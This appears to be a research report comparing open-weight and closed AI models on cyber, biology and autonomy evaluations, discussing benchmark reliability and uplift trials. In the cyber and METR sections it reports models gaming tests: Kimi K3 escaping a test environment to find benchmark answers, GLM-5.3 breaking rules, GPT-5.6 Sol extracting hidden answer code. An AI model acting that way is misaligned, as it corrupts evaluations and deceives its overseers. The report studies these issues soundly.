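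DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same split. It was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 Pro and wasn't among the best models at hacking even then.

The table puts the three open-weight models together. A dash means that these assessments gave no figure.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
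|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2026 | July | June | April |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 57 | 51 | 44 |
| Overall lag | 1 to 6 months, depending on the method | 6 months (CAISI) | 8 months (CAISI) |
| Cyber lag, CAISI | – | 4 months | – |
| Lag on narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI | – | 4 months | 5 months |
| Lag on "The Last Ones", UK AISI | – | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |
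| ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | – |
| Average step in "The Last Ones" | 17 | 11 | – |

Wherever two of these models took the same test, the one with the higher index score did better. This is good evidence for overall rankings, since a reader who knew only the index would have ranked the models' hacking ability correctly. The three models are 6 or 7 index points apart, and their ranking also matches their order by age.

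UK AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Even if the lag estimates are right, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 came out two months later at about the level of the best models from just before those jumps. It was only four months behind, but in CAISI's tests it scored 21% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. UK AISI warned that its lag estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

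On 14 August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. That is within 3 points of CAISI's result for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier. scaling01 had expected Chinese models to take 11 months to match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's general index. Anyone who used that forecast to plan for the spread of exploit-building skills would have had less than half the time they expected.

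Several groups with different interests agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and may benefit from warnings about open-weight models. Z.ai had the opposite interest, in appearing safe, but it also wanted to advertise a capable model.

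### Leaders change places within cyber

Cyber is itself a collection of skills, and the best model depends on which one the test measures. CAISI's results for the two strongest American models of spring 2026 are the clearest example:

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 66% | 71% |

On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of 285 hacking challenges on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did so badly, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 5 points. That lead could easily be luck, since each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at these challenges. But Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is much too large to be luck, and it clearly disappeared on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

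Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" are enough to separate Kimi K3 from the leaders but not to rank the leaders. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts. An early version of Mythos Preview also managed three, and a newer version managed six. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference of three or more would still turn up about a quarter of the time.

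The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them matters even more when comparing countries. In June 2026, security researchers judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Mythos in some bug-finding work, and the security company Semgrep said GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Yet GLM-5.2 got little more than a third of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. Both results can be right, but a headline that Chinese AI has caught up "in cybersecurity" hides the difference between them. A model that finds flaws well is useful to defenders, who only need to fix them, while an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

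GLM-5.3's results were similarly uneven. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests work on real software flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But it did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Barry found that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many tests, and that it matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that means January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. On ExploitBench alone, it looked two or three months closer to the frontier.

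### Training priorities

The simplest explanation for these differences is that developers train for different things. GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for this. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and credited all the improvement to further training. Most of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. GLM-5.3's exploit score was more than double that of GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier.

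Accounts differ on whether Z.ai trained the model specifically for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it did, while eWeek described the cyber skills as "emergent", meaning that they appeared without being a direct target. Z.ai also reported a 50% gain on its own coding benchmark, so some of the improvement in hacking may have come from better programming.

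A developer can change its cyber ranking much faster than it can build a new base model. An estimate of who leads in hacking can therefore go out of date in a couple of months, and a developer's last model is a poor guide to how well its next one will hack. Outsiders may also be able to improve a model's hacking ability quickly. Slater told Axios that Armadin's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. Few attackers have that much skill, though some governments do.

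Training priorities might also explain why Kimi K3 was so strong at front-end coding and office work and weaker at hacking, since Moonshot's customers pay for the first two. This is plausible, but the test results don't show what Moonshot trained on, and the same explanation could fit almost any uneven set of scores.

### Long tasks

A second explanation is that open-weight models know enough about hacking but struggle to carry out long attacks. The lags UK AISI measured are longer on ranges than on narrow tasks for both models it tested. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. Irregular similarly thinks Kimi K3 trails the leaders less because it lacks security knowledge than because it has trouble staying on course through setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack.

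In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, connects this to his broader view that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed models. He suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 for common benchmarks in a way that made it more brittle. If so, the weakness exposed by the cyber tests would also show up in other unfamiliar work.

However, Kimi K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of simulated business projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis keeps the test private, so Moonshot couldn't have trained on its questions. Kimi K3 therefore doesn't have a general problem with long tasks. Mistakes may matter more in attacks, because one wrong step can end an attack, while a slightly worse spreadsheet still earns marks.

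UK AISI acknowledges that its results can't distinguish between the two causes. A model that stops at step 11 may lack the skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of the task. The cause affects how dangerous the model is, because a human hacker working with it could put it back on course but might not be able to supply a missing skill. If long tasks are the main problem, a skilled team using Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 is alone.

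### Distillation

Michael Kratsios, the science adviser to the American government, accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain the gap between Kimi K3's general and cyber results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking. A company that collected Claude's answers in bulk would therefore get plenty of good examples of programming and office work but few of exploits, and its model would learn those tasks better than hacking.

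The explanation fits the gap in cyber scores, but so does the possibility that Moonshot had put little effort into its models' hacking ability. Telling the two apart would require evidence about the training data, such as records of large numbers of requests to Claude from accounts linked to Moonshot.

Distillation may also explain less than it seems to. Chinese models were already weaker in cyber in September 2025, long before Fable, although their developers might have copied earlier American models. Even after CAISI switched off its outer filters, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only a few points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so a model could copy Opus 4.8 perfectly, including its hacking ability, and still be far behind the leaders.

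Moonshot's later progress is also evidence that distillation isn't the full explanation. Three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot had a version of its successor that solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own exploit test, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. That jump would be hard to explain if Moonshot's models could do only what Claude's filters let through. Copying may have helped with Kimi K3's general skills, but Moonshot evidently had some other way of teaching a model to hack.

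### Removing hacking skills on purpose

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, shows a developer deliberately lowering its model's hacking ability. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. These are the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

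| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, which reduced its odds of success by slightly more than half. But the rest of the new training had multiplied those odds by 19, so the released model's odds were still more than eight times Kimi K3's. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and that Moonshot trained the new one with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets much better at programming apparently also gets much better at exploits, even when its developer tries to prevent it.

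This is evidence for a world between the deep and contingent ones. General training accounted for most of the models' cyber ability, but Moonshot's choice of data was enough to change the order of close rivals. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash beat the released Kimi K3.1 Pro at exploits but would have lost to the uncut version. As late as December, Raschka found no open-weight model ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in overall ability.

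The cuts did little to lower the model's standing in ordinary work. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader of coding benchmarks would see two nearly equal models and could not tell that one developer had removed hacking material.

The 90.5% score also shows that a developer's released model can be less capable than the best one it can build, since Moonshot has trained at least one model that was better at hacking than the one it published. Moonshot could give that stronger model's capabilities to a government, while criminals can download only the version that scored 81%, at least until someone trains the missing skill back in.

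All of these figures come from Moonshot, which wanted to look both responsible and capable, and Moonshot also made the exploit test. The comparison between the cut and uncut versions is probably the most reliable, since it uses the same test on two versions of the same model. Moonshot's score for DeepSeek's model is less certain, because Moonshot may not have known how to get the model to perform at its best. But a developer has little reason to exaggerate a rival's result.

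### Harder tests and misleading passes

Direct tests of hacking now go out of date almost as fast as the models. In July 2026, the leading models averaged 76% on ExploitBench. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). ExploitBench can no longer show which of two leading models is better, though it can still show how far behind a weaker model is.

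Scores on narrow tasks can also understate the gap between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, 100% and 52% in three categories of narrow task, compared with 94%, 85% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement looks modest on those scores, but it was sharp in Irregular's tests on harder targets. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of real software, though it couldn't break into fully hardened targets.

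UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers didn't build in a route to the goal. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. UK AISI had again switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It hasn't yet reported results for other companies' models on this range, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic or Google there is unknown.

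The overall rankings showed little of this. In October, the Artificial Analysis index briefly ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although Moonshot said its own model was behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws. Arena's top fifteen still included no OpenAI model just over a week before UK AISI published its results.

A cyber score can also overstate a model's ability, because models sometimes cheat. Constantin recounts that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found GLM-5.3 succeeded in some multi-stage attacks but broke the rules to get some of its correct answers in other tests. A pass is normally a lower bound on ability, but only if the model did the task. Testers therefore have to read the records of what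 a model did as well as count its successes. A bare percentage from a developer's launch post deserves less trust than a lower one from a group that has checked those records.

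## Biological capability across developers

Biological capability is much harder to test than hacking, because nobody can safely let people try to make a weapon. Researchers use substitute tests, and the most realistic ones are slow and expensive. As a result, many public scores measure how well models answer questions about biology, but almost none compare how much different developers' models help people in a laboratory.

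### From exam questions to the laboratory

The simplest tests measure what a model knows. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. It covers background knowledge that a weapons project would need and leaves out anything too sensitive to publish. A model that does badly probably lacks that background, but a high score shows only that a model remembers facts, which is a small part of making a weapon. Remembering facts also closely tracks general capability. WMDP no longer separates the best models. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), describing a study by Epoch AI, calls it "now largely saturated".

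Laboratory work depends heavily on working out why experiments fail, and SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style questions don't test this. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many with a photograph, that describe a laboratory problem and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The model must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and any mistake scores zero on the question. Random guessing would succeed between one time in 16 and about one time in 1,000, depending on the length of the list.

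When the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came out in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. A model with a high score could probably give useful advice to someone whose experiment had failed. But the VCT leaves out overtly hazardous material, and it doesn't measure whether the person would understand the advice or have the manual skill to follow it.

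Agent tasks test whether a model can do a job itself, using software tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents computer-based tasks related to assembling viral DNA, including one in which the model programs a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models with biologists who had PhDs and coding experience. The models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but results were mixed where the work needed biological creativity. These tests run entirely on computers, so a design that passes might still fail in a laboratory.

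Uplift trials are the only one of these methods that includes the person, but they need many participants and sometimes months of work.

### Thirteen open-weight models on the same tests

In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published results for its own open-weight model, Beam, and twelve others on the same biology tests from SecureBio. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge. World-Class Biology requires written answers to problems that need rare expertise. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is like the VCT but focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. Reflection ran each model three times on every test.

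| Test | Questions or tasks | Best score | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 1st | 8th, 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 1st | 8th, 37.9% |
| VCT, text questions only | 107 | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 5th or lower, 50.5% | Joint 3rd, 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Beam, 61% | Joint 3rd, 60% | 1st |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | 10 | Three models, 100% | 4th or lower | 11th, 82.1% |
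| ABC-Bench, evading DNA-order screening | 10 | Kimi K3, 46.2% | 1st | 11th, 27.9% |

Beam ranked between first and eleventh, depending on the test. Inkling 1T, another open-weight model, ranked second on the VCT, seventh in molecular biology and tenth at evading screening. A reader who saw only one of these tests could misjudge either model's biological capability.

The overall rankings predicted performance in general biology better than in virology. In July, the Artificial Analysis index ranked Kimi K3 first of three models, followed by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 also led both tests of general biology, but on the virology test, the VCT, it scored below both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (52%). Whenever these models took the same cyber test, they ranked in the same order as on the index.

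Virology scores also did not rise with hacking scores. GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, yet it scored lower on both the VCT and the human-pathogen test. Kimi K3 scored 50.5% on the VCT, the same as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. This suggests that training a model to program and hack does little to improve its virology. Many of the questions these models still miss may also have debatable answers, in which case even a model that was better at virology would score only slightly higher.

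All 13 models beat SecureBio's human reference on the human-pathogen test. The lowest score was 48.3%, and a score of 31% is already better than the median expert's on questions matched to their speciality. Since every model did better than the experts, that comparison can't show which is the most dangerous. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists assessing AI that exceeds all human experts among the field's pressing and neglected problems.

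Three of the tested models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, also served as the judges for World-Class Biology and the screening task. Kimi K3, which is closely related to Kimi K2.6, scored highest on both. Judge bias is probably not the main reason, since Kimi K3 also scored highest on the molecular biology test, which has a fixed answer key. Still, it would have been better to use judges from outside the set of tested models.

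### What a hundred questions can separate

Beam placed first on the human-pathogen test with 183 correct answers in 300 attempts. GLM-5.2 had 182, and three other models had 180 each.

Running the test three times makes these scores look more precise than they are. Repeated runs average out variation in a model's answers to the same questions, but they don't add new questions. GLM-5.2 might have scored slightly better on a different set of 100.

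A rough calculation shows how large a gap has to be. Suppose two similar models get different results on a quarter of the questions, with each model ahead on about half of those. The standard error of the gap between their scores is then about

√(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of different questions. With 100 questions that is 5 percentage points. A gap usually needs to be about twice its standard error before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, which means about 10 points with 100 questions, 7 points with 200, and 32 points with only ten tasks.

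By this standard, the scores on the human-pathogen test don't establish an order among the top five models. GLM-5.2's 6-point lead over Kimi K3 on the VCT could also be luck. Kimi K3's 11-point lead over Beam in molecular biology is probably real. Its 10-point lead on World-Class Biology is borderline, particularly since the 96 questions come from only 46 scenarios, but together the two results are good evidence that Kimi K3 has more general biology knowledge than Beam. Beam was 18 points behind the leaders both times on the agent tasks, but that gap isn't conclusive with only ten tasks.

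The agent results also depend on which attempts are counted. At evading screening, Beam ranked eleventh on its average score but fifth, with 51.6%, when Reflection counted only the best attempt at each task. A user who can recognise a good answer and try again would get something closer to the best-attempt score, while a novice who has to trust the first answer would get the average.

### Comparing open and closed models

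SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Three of its tests allow a rough comparison with Reflection's results.

| Test | GPT-5.5, unreleased version | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |

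None of these gaps is large enough to rule out chance. The two groups also used different settings, and Reflection used a version of the human-pathogen test from July, after SecureBio had finished testing GPT-5.5. At most, these results show that the best open-weight models of 2026 were probably close to OpenAI's spring flagship at answering biology questions. OpenAI and other American companies have released stronger models since, so this isn't an estimate of the current gap.

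A separate evaluation of GLM-5.2 had a similar result. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The VCT scores can't go in the table because the two models were tested on different sets of questions. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the full test, which includes questions with images, while GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% in Reflection's evaluation, which used only text questions. Comparing the two figures directly would suggest that GLM-5.2 is better at virology, and there is no good reason to believe that.

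The VCT also doesn't clearly rank the top closed models. GPT-5.5 had the highest score SecureBio had recorded, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. But that margin only covers how much the score changes when the same model retakes the same test. The choice of questions adds a standard error of nearly 3 points, even with 322 questions. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert who took the test, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, at 48%. Three rival companies therefore have models that score far higher than most virologists.

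Refusals make the comparison harder still. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly answered 63.2% of the questions it attempted, 10 points above GPT-5.5's score, but it refused about 16% of the test. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 53%, level with GPT-5.5. Leaving out refused questions could inflate a model's score if the remaining questions are easier. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the human-pathogen questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of that test.

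A model can refuse a task and still help with it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined an agent task and then supplied much of the solution as a harmless-sounding alternative. A scorer who looked only for the refusal would have missed the help.

SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all tested under identical configurations. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the scores by the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The dashboard is much better than a general leaderboard for comparing developers in biology. It still ranks them on proxies for danger, since a model can give correct advice on fixing a failing experiment and be of little use to someone with no lab experience.

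Developers' own reports are harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thinks only these question sets allow easy numerical comparison between companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each gave useful details that the others left out.

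### What happens when people use the models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight sets, including the VCT and ABC-Bench. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts also attempted, novices with models scored higher than the experts.

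The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. The novices asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. A model's test score is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it will help a novice, and a gap of a few points between two developers' models could easily disappear when novices use them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial, run in a real laboratory, that found no significant benefit from AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

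Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Those with access did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small decrease in the chance of success and a substantial increase. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

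These results are less contradictory than they seem, because a model can supply the knowledge someone lacks at a computer but can't supply manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience. It starts from the same point, that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge.

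UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success on the one task where they could test for it. UK AISI hasn't published enough detail to explain the difference. Keener or more able novices may use the model more, which would produce UK AISI's pattern even if using the model didn't improve their results.

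*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk than help for novices. Experts already have the manual skills, so missing knowledge is more likely to be what holds them back. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it tested 33 biologists on a planning exercise. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. The exercise was on paper, so it doesn't show whether experts would also do better in a laboratory.

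None of these trials shows which developer's model helps most. Zhang et al. and Hong et al. let people switch freely between companies' models. This is realistic, since a criminal could do the same, but it makes the companies' contributions impossible to separate. Anthropic designed its trial to assess its own model.

A laboratory trial comparing developers' models would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of novices could finish the work with one company's model and 10% with another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 430 people for each model. Hong and colleagues had 77 people in their AI group and ran 39 four-hour sessions. The comparison would need more than five times as many people as their whole study, and both companies would probably have replaced their models before it finished.

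### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection compared two developers' models in a small written trial. It gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, and asked each person to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. None had a scientific background, and each had five hours and could use only the assigned model. An outside expert marked the plans against 14 criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
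| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

Kimi K3's mean score is more than 16 times Beam's, but one participant accounts for almost all of the difference. That participant scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total, while the other nine averaged about 1. If the two models were equally helpful and Reflection had assigned people at random, the same participant could just as easily have landed in Beam's group and made Beam look far more dangerous.

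Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant but still calls it evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. It also concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked with only the internet, so it can't show how much either model added. One of ten novices got more than half marks with Kimi K3, but ten people are too few to tell whether that was a fluke or whether a small minority of novices benefit a lot.

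Reflection also had an interest in finding low risk, because it wanted to release Beam's weights. It took sensible precautions, such as hiding the models' names from participants and having outside experts help write the marking scheme. It also published Beam's first place on the human-pathogen test, although that result weakened the case for release.

The larger problem is that Reflection chose to judge Beam by how much danger it would add beyond existing open-weight models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this comparison with earlier models a relative capability assessment. It is a reasonable way to decide whether one more release changes much. But if Kimi K3 was already too dangerous to release, Beam could pass this test and also be too dangerous.

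### The missing government comparison

Government testers have published scores for Chinese and American models on the same cyberattacks, but they haven't done the same for biological weapons. CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 measures capability in cyber, software engineering, mathematics and science, including some ordinary biology. Its only test on sensitive biology, according to CAISI, "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model that answered every question at length but incorrectly would look less safe on this test than a model with expert knowledge that refused to answer.

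The capability results in CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking cover the same four areas, and its published capability results for Kimi K3 cover hacking. These assessments therefore provide no support for the claim that the American government has found Chinese models to be behind in biological weapons capability, or for the claim that they have caught up.

UK AISI has tested biology more thoroughly. By late 2025, every frontier model it was testing beat human experts at laboratory troubleshooting, and the best scored almost 90% higher. But it pools its results and says it doesn't aim to compare particular models or developers.

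Governments have good reason not to announce which model is best at helping with pathogens, since that would tell anyone seeking such help which model to use. CTC Sentinel (2026) notes that an American executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process. If that process covers biology, officials may learn which developer is ahead, while everyone else has to rely on question sets and a few small trials.

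## Autonomy and AI research capability across developers

METR's time horizons are the best-known public measure of autonomous operation. They measure skill at long software tasks, a skill a model would need to operate on its own, but not whether it would hide from people or copy itself. METR has measured many American models but few Chinese ones, so there is little public evidence on how the two countries' newest models compare.

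### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR's suite has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

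The model makes six attempts at each task. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% chance of success on 20-minute tasks. This makes k about 0.92, so each doubling of a task's length cuts o3's odds of success nearly in half. On a three-hour task, its chance of success would be about 35%.

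o3's 92-minute horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take people, not how long o3 can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do, and the tasks are tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons predicted from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Time horizons are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how much work a model will finish in an office.

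### Why the 2026 estimates are so uncertain

To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it is running out of them. Most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). METR expanded the suite in January 2026 but acknowledged that even the new version had few tasks the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). It now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

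With few long tasks, a handful of results can move the whole curve. In an example from *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. The post warns against drawing conclusions about the United States and China from just 14 samples.

The estimates also depend on how METR analyses the results. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Cheating makes a much bigger difference. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what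 METR does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Even under its usual rule, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom, or three doublings. Horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so the interval covers almost 11 months of progress. Most estimates of China's lag behind the United States are shorter than that.

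Errors in the human times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But such an error would move every model's horizon the same way, so it matters less for deciding which model is ahead.

These are some of the latest published values. A dash means that the source gives no interval.

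| Developer | Model | Date of estimate | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | June 2025 | 31 minutes | 13 to 64 minutes |
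| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | June 2025 | 5 minutes | 2 to 11 minutes |

The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The Anthropic values come from *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) and *The Autonomous Frontier* (Zero Shot Press, 2026).

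METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 before its March correction, which could have lowered the figure to about 11.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then be no better than Claude Opus 4.6, despite being released five months later. That is hard to believe given GPT-5.6 Sol's results elsewhere. The apparent lack of a lead probably reflects the shortage of long tasks and the runs that METR counted as failures.

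### What METR found about DeepSeek and Qwen

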